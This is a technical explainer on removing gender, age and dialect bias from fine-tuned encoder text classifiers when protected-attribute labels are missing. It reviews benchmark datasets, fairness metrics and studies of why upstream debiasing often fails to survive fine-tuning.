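# Debiasing encoder language models during fine-tuning without protected-attribute labels

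## What is being debiased, and why are the labels missing?

A text classifier sorts text into classes, for example by marking a tweet as hateful or harmless, or matching a biography to an occupation. Many text classifiers are built on an encoder language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of text how to turn a passage into a list of numbers. Those numbers often carry information about protected attributes, such as the gender, race or age of the person who wrote the passage or whom it describes, and the classifier can use that information even when it should not affect the result. Debiasing means changing the model or its training to prevent this. Most debiasing methods need a label that records the protected attribute for every training example, but those labels often do not exist, so label-free methods try to debias the classifier without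 them.

### From a biography to an occupation

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected several hundred thousand online biographies and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. In their made-up example, Nancy Lee is a registered nurse who went to Lehigh University and has worked in weight loss surgery and patient support. The first sentence of her biography states her job, so the classifier is given only the rest and has to pick "nurse" from 28 occupations.

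A classifier built on BERT does this in two steps. The encoder splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words), passes them through a stack of layers in which each token's numbers take in information from the tokens around it, and puts out one vector for the whole text. In BERT-Base, the standard size, that vector has 768 numbers. It is the embedding of the biography. The classification layer, usually a single layer of weights, then turns the embedding into a score for each occupation, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, write the whole thing compactly as

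$$\pi(x) = h(\mathrm{Enc}(x)),$$

where $x$ is the text, $\mathrm{Enc}$ the encoder, $h$ the classification layer and $\pi(x)$ the list of probabilities. The prediction, $\hat{y}$, is the occupation with the highest one.

Pretraining gives BERT a general model of language, and fine-tuning teaches it to choose from a list of occupations. Developers run the model on biographies whose occupations they know, measure its error with a loss function, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss. In full fine-tuning, they adjust every weight in the encoder and the classification layer, roughly 110 million in BERT-Base. An alternative that requires less computation is to add a small trainable module, called an adapter, inside the encoder and keep the encoder's own weights fixed.

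Compared with full fine-tuning, adapters lose little accuracy on some tasks and more on others. In *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) got 84.4% accuracy on the biographies with an adapter and 84.1% with full fine-tuning. On a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, the adapter reached 87.3% and full fine-tuning 93.5%. In *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2024) used a wider adapter on the same kind of tweets and came within about a percentage point of full fine-tuning.

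Developers can also classify text by prompting a large generative model, without fine-tuning. According to Leteno and colleagues, developers now have two main ways to make a text classifier fair. They can write the fairness requirement into the prompt or debias the model during fine-tuning. Label-free methods for encoders take the second approach.

### How gender becomes a shortcut

Suppose two biographies both mention hospitals, patients and surgery, but one describes a nurse and the other a surgeon. In the data of De-Arteaga and colleagues, nurses are mostly women, while only 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set are. A model that leans towards "nurse" when a biography contains "she" will therefore be right more often than one that ignores the pronoun. Any feature that improves prediction lowers the loss, so fine-tuning will tend to strengthen the link between pronoun and occupation. *BLIND*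 (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) treats this kind of social bias as a case of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data.

Changing only the gender words in a text can show whether a classifier relies on the shortcut. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped "he" and "she" throughout. They tested three classifiers simpler than BERT. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with a classifier that only records which words occur, 12.2% with one that averages word vectors, and 4.6% with a recurrent neural network, which reads the text in order.

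When the researchers deleted the subject's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs" before training, the differences between men and women shrank and overall accuracy stayed roughly the same. Some differences remained because the rest of the text still indicates gender. To show this, the researchers drew 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations and trained new classifiers to predict gender from the scrubbed text. Each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, so knowing the occupation didn't help and guessing would score 50%. The word-counting classifier scored 65.5% and the recurrent network 68.2%.

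The recurrent network's attention weights, which show how much each word counts towards its output, point to some of the words responsible: "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". When the team trained the occupation classifier on scrubbed text, its attention to "women" increased, apparently because it used the word in place of the missing pronouns.

BERT's embeddings also contain some information about gender when it is fine-tuned on biographies without names or pronouns. Hauzenberger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Base on such biographies, froze it, and trained a small classifier to predict gender from the embeddings. The classifier was right about 67% of the time, averaged over men and women.

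An encoder can learn protected attributes even from balanced data. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) built tweet datasets in which each class contained equal shares of each group, so the protected attribute did not help predict the class. They trained a recurrent encoder to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, and could still recover a racial label from its embeddings 64.5% of the time. When they skewed the data so that one group supplied 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, the figure rose to 73.5%. An encoder evidently picks up a good deal about authors by learning to process their language, and skewed data then make that information useful for prediction.

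An embedding can contain information about a protected attribute without leading to unequal treatment. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their network also gave weight to the word "women" in occupations that it recognised about equally well for men and women.

### Attributes with telltale words and attributes without

Gender is unusual among protected attributes because English marks it with pronouns, titles, most first names and nouns such as "mother". A method can search for these words and delete, swap or balance them without anyone labelling examples for gender. Several debiasing methods that need no labels work this way, and Masoudian and colleagues object that such methods cannot handle age, race or political views. These methods also cannot handle gender once the gendered words are gone from the text.

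A few phrases do reveal a writer's age. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016) reports that one team in a competition to predict age and gender searched for "I'm" followed by a number, and for phrases like "my wife" or "my girlfriend". But few tweets state the writer's age. It mostly shows in topics, slang and punctuation, each of which is a weak hint. Much the same is true of political views outside explicitly political text.

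Race falls somewhere in between, at least where it shows up as dialect. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) found spellings that their statistical model ties very strongly to African-American English. "Talmbout", for "talking about", was about 810 times as probable in language the model linked to black neighbourhoods as in other language. A word list could catch that spelling but would miss most of the signal, since Elazar and Goldberg's classifiers also consistently assigned the right racial label to tweets about wanting a tan or having too much homework. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting every correlated word would not be feasible even for gender.

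### Why the labels are missing

For each training example, a label-dependent method learns from the text, the right answer for the task, and the protected attribute. Developers always have the first two because they need them to train the classifier, but they may lack the protected attribute for several reasons.

Authors most readily cite privacy law as the reason labels are missing. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) says that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the collection of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership. It also says that the consumer finance regulator in the United States requires lenders to be fair without collecting or using an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Gender and age are not on the European list, so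 the regulation explains missing labels for race or politics better than it explains missing labels for gender.

Where the law allows asking about protected attributes, people may decline to answer. Wang and colleagues mention job applicants who hide their gender in fields dominated by the other sex, and a finding that only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta's platforms. The people who withhold this information may well be those with the most reason to fear discrimination, in which case the remaining labels are a skewed sample.

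Labels can also be expensive to collect. Software can sometimes extract the attribute from the data, as with pronouns in a biography, but other attributes need human annotators or experts. Orgad and Belinkov add that existing labels are often too coarse. They tend to leave out people who are neither men nor women, and combinations of attributes such as race and gender.

People who build a dataset often don't think to record the protected attribute because they are studying a different question. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, paid crowdworkers to label 80,000 tweets for abuse. They cut seven categories down to four over several trial rounds and collected five judgements per tweet, but did not ask about the race of the people who wrote the tweets. The dataset later became a standard one for studying whether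 hate speech classifiers treat African-American English unfairly, so researchers had to get racial labels from elsewhere.

The last reason is scale. Masoudian and colleagues point out that label-dependent methods typically need a separate training run for each attribute, so the work grows in proportion to the number of attributes. It grows faster if a developer wants to be able to debias for any combination of attributes. Three attributes would then require seven debiased models plus the original. Separate runs aren't always necessary, since Hauzenberger and colleagues removed gender and age together in one run about as well as one at a time. But that requires both labels on the training examples, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing labels.

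Developers can also guess the missing attribute from something correlated with it, such as a postcode or a name. Wang and colleagues warn that if the correlation is weak or wrong, the guess can make a model look more or less biased than it is. Two of the four standard datasets in this field rely on such guesses.

### The four standard datasets

Researchers need protected-attribute labels to test a method that trains without them. They withhold the labels during training, then use them to measure the remaining bias. Most experiments therefore use a few datasets for which someone has obtained these labels.

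| Dataset | Task | Approximate size | Protected attribute | Where the attribute label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | Predict one of 28 occupations from a biography | 400,000 biographies | Gender (two groups) | Pronouns in the biography |
| FDCL18 | Sort tweets into hateful, abusive, spam or none of these | 62,000 tweets | Race, through dialect (two groups) | A statistical model's guess from the words of the tweet |
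| PAN16 | Predict whether a tweet mentions another user | 200,000 tweets | Gender (two groups) and age (five groups) | Annotators who looked up the author's LinkedIn profile |
| Twitter sentiment | Predict whether a tweet is positive or negative | 100,000 to 176,000 tweets | Race, through dialect (two groups) | A statistical model that combines the author's location with the words |

BIOS is a collection of biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues built by searching a public archive of web pages for lines in which a name was followed by "is a" and a job title. The gender labels need no annotation because they come from the pronouns in each biography, which researchers then delete. People usually write such biographies themselves, or someone close to them does, so the pronoun probably matches the gender the person identifies with. The labels include only men and women. The occupations range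 in size from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors.

The PAN16 labels took manual work. According to Rangel and colleagues, annotators looked for LinkedIn profiles that listed a Twitter account. They took the author's age from a birth date or, more often, from the year a degree began. A start between 1997 and 2006 put the author in the 25–34 group, so someone who started university at 40 would be put in the wrong group. The annotators judged gender from the name and photograph. Two people labelled each author, and a third settled disagreements. The mention task came later and needs no annotation, because researchers only record whether a tweet contains another user's handle and then delete the handle.

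Both dialect datasets derive from work by Blodgett and colleagues, who started with 59.2 million tweets geolocated in the United States. They matched each tweet to its census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the racial make-up of the places each user tweeted from. A statistical model then learned which words go with which make-up. The model gives each tweet its own mixture, so a tweet from a mostly black neighbourhood can still count as standard English if its wording fits. The researchers describe the census figures as a rough proxy, and note that not all African Americans speak African-American English and not all its speakers are African American.

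For the Twitter sentiment set, Elazar and Goldberg took tweets from this collection whose group the model predicted with more than 80% confidence. They labelled each tweet positive or negative by its emojis, then removed the emojis. For FDCL18, Hauzenberger and colleagues ran the dialect model on the abuse tweets of Founta and colleagues and accepted any label with a score above 50%. The FDCL18 labels are probably noisier, because this cut-off is lower and the model was trained on tweets from 2013, while the abuse tweets date from 2017.

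In both datasets, the "race" label describes a way of writing, and another model assigned it based on the words in the text. A classifier that recovers the label from an embedding is largely relearning that model's rule, which helps explain why the label is so easy to recover. With an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, Hauzenberger and colleagues recovered it 93% of the time on FDCL18, compared with 67% for gender on BIOS. A method that lowers the 93% has made the embeddings less sensitive to dialect, but we can't tell from these labels whether it has also made the classifier fairer to black authors who write standard English.

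### Two aims

Debiasing methods pursue two different goals. Representational fairness means that embeddings carry little information about the protected attribute. Empirical fairness means that predictions, or error rates, do not differ between groups. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the harm of encoding a sensitive attribute in embeddings from the harm of making systematically worse predictions for some groups.

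If an embedding contained no trace of gender, a classification layer that used only that embedding could not treat men and women differently on average. Elazar and Goldberg proved a result of this kind for their balanced data, but then found that they could not remove the trace completely. Partial removal does not guarantee equal treatment. An embedding can also contain a lot of information about gender that the classification layer does not use. The information in the embedding and the differences in treatment therefore need to be measured separately.

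### Measuring what the embedding gives away

To test representational fairness, researchers freeze the fine-tuned model, compute embeddings, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the protected attribute from them. Leakage is the probe's performance on held-out examples. Hauzenberger and colleagues train five two-layer probes and report the best result, since a weak probe would make any model appear free of leakage.

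Plain accuracy is a poor score for a probe. If 900 of 1,000 test examples come from men, a probe that always answers "man" is 90% accurate and has learned nothing. Balanced accuracy avoids this by computing the accuracy within each group and then averaging:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\text{examples of group } k \text{ that the probe gets right}}{\text{all examples of group } k},$$

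where $K$ is the number of groups. The probe that always says "man" gets 100% of the men and none of the women, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

Chance level for $K$ groups is $1/K$, which is 50% for two groups and 20% for the five age groups of PAN16 (18–24, 25–34, 35–49, 50–64, and 65 and over). A perfectly debiased model would bring the probe down to that level. The scores only make sense relative to chance, because a balanced accuracy of 42% would be no sign of leakage for gender but is more than twice chance for age.

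The age scores on PAN16 deserve particular caution. Of the 428 English-language authors whom Rangel and colleagues list, only six are 65 or over. Balanced accuracy weights the five age groups equally, so a fifth of the score depends on how well the probe classifies tweets by six people. If tweets by the same person appear in both the training and the test data, the probe may partly be recognising individuals. The published age scores also differ between studies. For a fully fine-tuned BERT-Base without debiasing, Hauzenberger and colleagues report 53.6% and Masoudian and colleagues 42.3%, although their gender and dialect scores agree to within a point.

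### Measuring how predictions differ

For empirical fairness the most common measure in this field is the TPR gap. The true positive rate (TPR) of a group is the share of its members in a class whom the classifier correctly puts in that class. For group $g$ and occupation $y$,

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=g,\, Y=y),$$

where $Y$ is the true occupation, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one and $G$ the person's group. The gap is the rate for one group minus the rate for the other:

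$$\mathrm{Gap}_{g,y} = \mathrm{TPR}_{g,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{\sim g,y}.$$

The word-counting classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues, trained with pronouns left in, recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female ones. The gap for women is 54.5 − 71 = −16.5 percentage points. In a group of 1,000 surgeons with the same proportions as the test set, 146 women and 854 men, the classifier would find about 80 of the women and 606 of the men. Women would make up 14.6% of the group but only 11.6% of those found, so a recruiter who relied on the classifier would get a shortlist even more unequal than the profession.

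Leteno and colleagues use a related measure, equality of opportunity, which compares each group with everyone in the class instead of with the other group. The classifier finds 68.6% of all surgeons, and its rate is 14.1 points lower for women and 2.4 points higher for men. These gaps look smaller than the gap between women and men, even though the data are the same, so it matters which measure a paper reports.

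BIOS has 28 occupations and so 28 gaps. The usual summary is the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \mathrm{Gap}_{g,y}^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes. Squaring stops a gap in favour of women from cancelling one in favour of men, and it makes large gaps count for more. With three occupations and gaps of −16.5, 5 and 0 points, the result is about 10 points, while the plain average of their sizes is about 7. For an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, Orgad and Belinkov report 0.136 on BIOS, or 13.6 points, and 0.267 on Twitter sentiment.

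For the same BERT on BIOS, they also found a correlation of 0.81 between the gaps and the gender make-up of each occupation in the training data. The more one gender dominated an occupation, the more the classifier favoured that gender in it, as one would expect if the classifier uses gender as a shortcut.

Orgad and Belinkov add three broader measures. Independence holds if the classifier assigns each label at the same rate to every group, even if the groups' true occupations differ. Leteno and colleagues call this demographic parity. Separation holds if people with the same true occupation get the same distribution of predictions regardless of group, so it is closely related to the TPR gap. Sufficiency compares people who received the same prediction. Among those labeled "surgeon", for example, the share who really are surgeons should be the same for women as for men. If it is higher for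 women, the classifier in effect requires stronger evidence to label a woman a surgeon than to label a man one.

These measures can conflict. A classifier that made no mistakes would satisfy separation and sufficiency, but if most surgeons are men, it would label more men than women as surgeons, which violates independence. Orgad and Belinkov avoid this conflict by testing on balanced data, with equal numbers from each group in every class, so that a perfect classifier satisfies all three.

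They score each measure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express how far apart two probability distributions are, with zero meaning they match. They then sum the divergences over groups, and also over classes for separation and sufficiency. The totals depend on the number of classes, so BERT's sufficiency scores of 1.559 on the 28 occupations of BIOS and 0.027 on the two classes of Twitter sentiment do not show that the first model is nearly sixty times as unfair.

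## Why can fine-tuning undo earlier debiasing?

Upstream debiasing means debiasing an encoder such as BERT once, before anyone fine-tunes it. Its appeal is that developers could then train the model on their own tasks without collecting any protected-attribute labels. It also suits how encoders are used, since a few organisations pretrain them and many others adapt them. But upstream debiasing only helps if the effect survives fine-tuning, and in most experiments much of it does not.

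### The bias transfer hypothesis

Upstream debiasing assumes that the stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over through fine-tuning and cause harm in the final task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) call this the bias transfer hypothesis in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. In a weaker version, the pretrained model accounts for most of the harm but not all of it. Under either version, making the pretrained model less biased should make the finished classifier less biased too.

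The team tested this on RoBERTa-Base with two tasks: BIOS, with the pronouns removed from the biographies, and detecting toxic comments in a set of just under 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Toxicity classifiers tend to flag harmless comments that contain words such as "gay" or "queer", so the team tracked false alarms for 50 words that name social groups.

They also needed a bias score for RoBERTa before fine-tuning, when it cannot yet predict occupations. For BIOS they used short sentences such as "she is a nurse", and compared the probability of each sentence with its probability when the occupation is hidden:

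$$\mathrm{PRB}_y = \log\frac{p_{y,\text{she}}}{\pi_{y,\text{she}}} - \log\frac{p_{y,\text{he}}}{\pi_{y,\text{he}}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability with occupation $y$ in place, and $\pi$ is the probability with it masked. Suppose naming the occupation "nurse" makes the sentence with "she" four times as probable and the sentence with "he" half as probable. The score is then $\log 4 - \log 0.5$, or about 2.1. A score of zero means the occupation favours neither pronoun. After fine-tuning, the researchers measured bias by dividing the true positive rate for women by the rate for men, whereas most other studies subtract one rate from the other.

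### Changing the encoder changed little

Steed and colleagues altered RoBERTa in three ways before fine-tuning it. They added random noise to its embedding matrix, replaced all its weights with random ones so that it had no pretraining, and applied a debiasing method called SentDebias.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced SentDebias in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*. They take sentences from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit, swap the gendered words to make pairs, and run both versions through the encoder. A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then finds a few directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ in the embedding space that capture gender. To debias an embedding $h$, they subtract the part of it that lies along those directions. Steed and colleagues applied this to word embeddings and added a multiplier $\gamma$ to control the strength:

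$$\hat{h} = h - \gamma \sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle h, v_j \rangle v_j.$$

SentDebias originally uses a debiasing strength of $\gamma = 1$, and Steed and colleagues raised it to as much as 50. This lowered the pronoun score as intended, but the fine-tuned classifiers hardly changed. At every strength, RoBERTa's rate of correctly identifying surgeons was still about 1.3 times as high for men as for women. Across all 28 occupations, the ratios at $\gamma = 50$ had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the model without debiasing. De-Arteaga and colleagues' word-counting classifier had almost the same ratio for surgeons without any pretraining, although its input included the pronouns.

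A correlation of 0.96 means that the same occupations favoured the same gender to the same relative extent. It doesn't alone show that the gaps stayed as large, because halving every gap on the log scale would give a perfect correlation. The researchers' plots of individual occupations show that the gaps did stay about as large, since the lines for nurses and surgeons are nearly flat as $\gamma$ rises.

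At $\gamma = 1$, the formula removes the gender component completely. At $\gamma = 50$, it overshoots and leaves a component 49 times as large as the original, pointing the other way. A classifier can use this reversed signal as easily as the original one, so the most useful part of this test is the flat line around $\gamma = 1$.

The version without pretraining is stronger evidence. A RoBERTa with random weights has no stereotypes to transfer, and its pronoun scores did not correlate with the pretrained model's. After fine-tuning on BIOS, it was less accurate than the pretrained model (80.4% against 86.3%), but the two models' TPR ratios correlated at 0.93. It had evidently learned almost the same pattern of bias from the biographies alone. The correlation was 0.90 with Gaussian noise and 0.67 with uniform noise, which changed the pattern somewhat more.

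On the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping pretraining slightly lowered the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments with the word "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew. Skipping pretraining also reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 67.4%, too large a loss to justify the small reduction in median bias.

### How much comes from the task data

RoBERTa's bias before fine-tuning does correlate with its bias afterwards, at 0.43 on BIOS and 0.59 on the toxicity task. This could mean that bias transfers, or that the pretraining text and the task data contain the same stereotypes. To separate the two, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression. For BIOS it has the form

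$$\log(\text{TPR ratio}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 (\text{pronoun score}) + \beta_2 (\text{share of women}) + \text{other terms},$$

where the share of women is their share of the biographies in that occupation, and the other terms allow for differences between sentence templates and between versions of the model.

For unmodified RoBERTa, the pronoun score alone explained about 3% of the variation in the TPR ratio. Adding the share of women raised this to 50%, and the coefficient on the pronoun score changed from slightly positive to slightly negative. Across all pretrained versions combined, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of women was associated with a 6.5% higher TPR ratio. Lowering the pronoun score by 0.3, about what SentDebias achieved for nurses, was associated with a change of only 0.5%, in the wrong direction.

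The toxicity results are less one-sided. A 10-point rise in the share of toxic mentions of a group word was associated with 6.3% more false alarms, and a rise of one standard deviation in the model's negative associations with the word was associated with 3.7% more. These two effects are hard to compare because their units differ. For the untouched model, the coefficient on upstream bias was 0.569 before the researchers controlled for the task data and 0.591 afterwards. If the task data explained the link, that coefficient should have fallen. The regression is evidence against bias transfer on BIOS, but some transfer seems to remain on the toxicity task.

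### Why balancing the task data did not help

Steed and colleagues tried to close the gap by balancing the number of men and women in each occupation, discarding biographies of the more common gender. In a group of 1,000 surgeons with 146 women, full balance means discarding 708 of the men. The TPR ratios barely changed, and their correlation with the originals was 0.94, even though the share of women in an occupation predicts the gap so well.

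The researchers' explanation is that the share of women was only a proxy for bias in the data. Discarding biographies changes the share of women among the surgeons, but not the wording of the biographies that remain. If female surgeons' biographies contain more wording typical of nurses' biographies than male surgeons' do, they will still do so after balancing. A pretrained encoder also already associates such wording with particular jobs.

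An experiment on the toxicity data supports the second half of this explanation. The researchers removed every comment containing the group words, so the classifier could not learn from them to associate "gay" with toxicity. The pretrained RoBERTa still made the association, and its pattern of false alarms correlated at 0.93 with the original model's. It even classified the single word "gay" as toxic. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had seen the word used as an insult on the web. When they repeated the experiment without pretraining, the correlation was only 0.09. But the model without pretraining developed the usual biases when even a few mentions were left in.

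So for toxicity, either source of bias was enough on its own. A model with no upstream bias learned the association from the task data, and a model with cleaned task data retained it from pretraining. This helps explain why upstream debiasing fails, and it suggests that cleaning the task data alone won't fix the problem either.

### Measuring bias as fine-tuning proceeds

Steed and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) also looked at what happens in between. They took seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families and debiased each in three ways:

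- Counterfactual data augmentation trains the model further on text in which gendered words have been swapped, so that "the doctor treated his patient" becomes "the doctor treated her patient".
- A projection method trains the model to remove gender from the vectors in all its layers while keeping the rest of their meaning.
- Dropout debiasing trains the model further while randomly switching off more of its internal connections than usual, in the hope that this breaks up unwanted associations.

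All three methods lowered the models' scores on tests of stereotypes. These tests pair a stereotypical sentence with one that isn't and count how often the model rates the stereotypical one as more likely. A model with no preference would do so half the time. But after fine-tuning, the debiased models tended to show more bias on BIOS and on a test of logical inference than models that had never been debiased. Debiasing tended to help only on a third task, rating how similar two sentences are.

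The researchers then fine-tuned BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Large, with and without debiasing, and measured task bias every 500 steps up to step 5,500. Bias rose on all three tasks. They conclude that during fine-tuning, the models relearn the biases that debiasing had removed.

The rising curves are weaker evidence of relearned bias than they seem. At the start of fine-tuning, the untrained classification layer recognises few members of any occupation, male or female, so the TPR gap has to be small. The gap can then grow simply because the model is learning the task. Bias also rose in the models without debiasing, which had nothing to relearn. The relevant test is whether the debiased models stay less biased than the others, and in several cases they were more biased even at the early checkpoints.

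Kaneko and colleagues suggest that the sentence similarity task fared better because of the amount and skew of its training data. It has 5,700 training examples, against 251,000 for BIOS and 392,700 for inference, so fine-tuning was much shorter. Its data also have the weakest skew towards masculine words by the team's measure. Three datasets are too few to tell whether size or skew matters more.

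They distinguish two ways in which task data can carry bias. Some texts are biased in themselves, while others introduce bias only when paired with a label, as when annotators decide that "a nurse is walking" implies "a woman is walking". A model picks up the first kind of bias when it learns to fill in missing words, but ordinary fine-tuning only trains it to predict labels. The link between text and label is therefore the more likely source of bias in these experiments.

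### When upstream debiasing carries over

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They debiased RoBERTa while fine-tuning it on one task, rather than debiasing it as a general language model. They then discarded the classification layer and fine-tuned the encoder again on a second task without debiasing. Only the first stage needs either attribute labels or a list of words the model should not rely on.

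In one test, they debiased a hate speech classifier on posts from the social network Gab and then trained it on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They measured bias with 77,000 artificial sentences that mention groups such as Muslims. For each of 25 group words, they took the difference between the false alarm rate on sentences containing that word and the overall rate, and then added up the differences. The total was 11.5 for a model trained only on Stormfront and 6.9 for the one debiased on Gab first.

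However, a model that went through both stages with no debiasing scored 8.3. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from training on more hate speech data, not from debiasing. The share was similar when the researchers swapped the two datasets. Debiasing on Gab made no difference on real posts from Stormfront. Debiasing directly on Stormfront worked best, with a total of 3.8 on the artificial sentences.

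Dialect is a better example of debiasing that carried over. The researchers removed dialect information while training on FDCL18, then trained on a second set of abusive tweets. They tested the classifier on tweets in African-American English, all of which they treated as harmless. It labelled 81.2% of them harmless, compared with 78.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 79.0% after two stages of training without debiasing.

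The approach failed for gender. The team debiased RoBERTa on BIOS and then trained it to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 for a model trained in the same two stages without debiasing, so some of the effect survived. But a model that had never been trained on BIOS had a gap of only 8.0 points, so skipping the first stage would have worked better.

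Fine-tuning can also lower a bias score without any debiasing. Liang and colleagues tested whether BERT associates men's names with careers and women's names with family, on a scale where zero means no association. BERT scored 0.477, and SentDebias brought this to −0.096. Fine-tuning BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with no debiasing, brought it to 0.036. Film reviews presumably do little to reinforce a link between names and careers. Applying SentDebias to the fine-tuned model then moved the score away from zero again, to −0.109.

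Liang and colleagues apply SentDebias after fine-tuning when there is a final task, because fine-tuning on each task produces a different encoder. Steed and colleagues applied it before fine-tuning, so their result does not show that it fails when applied afterward.

### Why the studies disagree

Jin and colleagues tested one pretrained model on six datasets and three kinds of bias, and claimed only that the effect of debiasing partly survives fine-tuning. Kaneko and colleagues say their own findings contradict that work, but they incorrectly describe it as using only two gender datasets and claiming that fine-tuning leaves debiased models unaffected.

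Kaneko et al. and Steed et al. changed how a general language model treats gendered words, then trained it on tasks unrelated to that change. Making a model less inclined to write "she" after "nurse" doesn't teach it another way to tell nurses from surgeons. In the tests where Jin et al. succeeded, debiasing and fine-tuning used nearly the same task, so a model that had learned to recognise hate speech without relying on the word "Muslim" could apply what it learned to a different forum.

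The studies also measured different kinds of harm. Most of the successes with hate speech concern false positives triggered by particular words, whereas the differences between men and women on BIOS come from many features of the text, most of which aren't on any word list.

The two groups also judge success differently. Jin and colleagues count upstream debiasing as a success if the model ends up less biased than one without it, even if it is still quite biased. Kaneko and colleagues stress that bias rises from its low starting point during fine-tuning. Both can be true of the same model. The groups largely agree on gender, since neither found that upstream debiasing reliably beats ordinary fine-tuning.

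### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that the shortcut lowers the loss. Upstream debiasing may stop an encoder from linking "husband" with nursing, but fine-tuning will restore the link if it improves predictions on the task data. The results for RoBERTa without pretraining show that the task data alone can produce the whole pattern of bias.

An analysis by Jin and colleagues suggests when this pressure is weak. They measured how much deleting a group word changes a hate speech classifier's output, and how strongly training pushes that change up or down. Debiasing on a related task lowered both measures, and they stayed low throughout the second stage. Apparently, relying on those words would have brought the encoder little improvement by then.

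Another explanation is forgetting. Neural networks often lose what they learned earlier when they are trained on something new, because the new training changes the same weights. Fine-tuning could erase debiasing in the same way. If forgetting were the main cause, bias could return even when the task data are neutral, since any large change to the weights might disturb the debiasing.

Another possibility is that debiasing only hid the gender information. SentDebias subtracts a few directions from the embeddings, but words such as "mother" and "husband" remain in the text, and the encoder can still compute gender from them. Kaneko and colleagues cite work on word vectors by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, who concluded that debiasing methods cover up gender bias without removing it. A low score on a stereotype test does not rule this out, because it only shows that the model no longer prefers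 certain sentences. Testing this explanation properly would require training probes on the embeddings before and after fine-tuning, which none of these studies did.

### Testing the forgetting explanation

In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) tested how task data affects the amount of bias that returns. They debiased BERT by swapping gendered words, then fine-tuned it on three datasets, varying the share of examples with feminine words from none to all and the number of examples from 100 to 10,000. They scored the model on StereoSet, which counts how often a model prefers the stereotypical sentence.

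Fine-tuning usually left the model more biased than the debiased model it started from, and smaller datasets brought back less bias. With the smallest datasets, the bias score stayed close to its level after debiasing. This fits the model relearning bias from the task data better than it fits hidden information reappearing at once. But smaller datasets also mean fewer updates to the weights, so the result also fits the model forgetting the debiasing.

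The team concludes from this that the debiased model's bias is an approximate lower bound on its bias after fine-tuning. They describe the bound as empirical, not proven. It applies only when the task data are biased. Liang and colleagues' film review result shows that a bias score can fall when the data are not biased.

The study's other results favour upstream debiasing more than its account of forgetting suggests. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks, with and without debiasing first, and the debiased model ended up less biased in all six comparisons. On BIOS, the bias score fell from 0.018 to 0.013 for BERT and from 0.030 to 0.018 for RoBERTa. Accuracy also fell by between 3 and 9 percentage points in each comparison, so part of the lower bias may reflect weaker classifiers. When the researchers debiased BERT for 25 passes through the data instead of 150, accuracy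 on BIOS recovered from 66.8% to 70.8%, close to the 72.2% of ordinary BERT. However, the bias score rose to 0.015, which reversed about 40% of the reduction.

To counter forgetting, Liu and colleagues designed a method called ProSocialTuning. It works on attention heads, the parts of the encoder that control which tokens exchange information:

1. Measure how much each head contributes to stereotyped pronoun predictions, before and after debiasing.
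2. Select the heads whose contribution fell.
3. Estimate how much each head matters for the task, by testing how much random noise its weights can tolerate.
4. Fine-tune with an added penalty for moving the selected heads away from their debiased weights. The penalty is strongest for the heads that matter most for the task.

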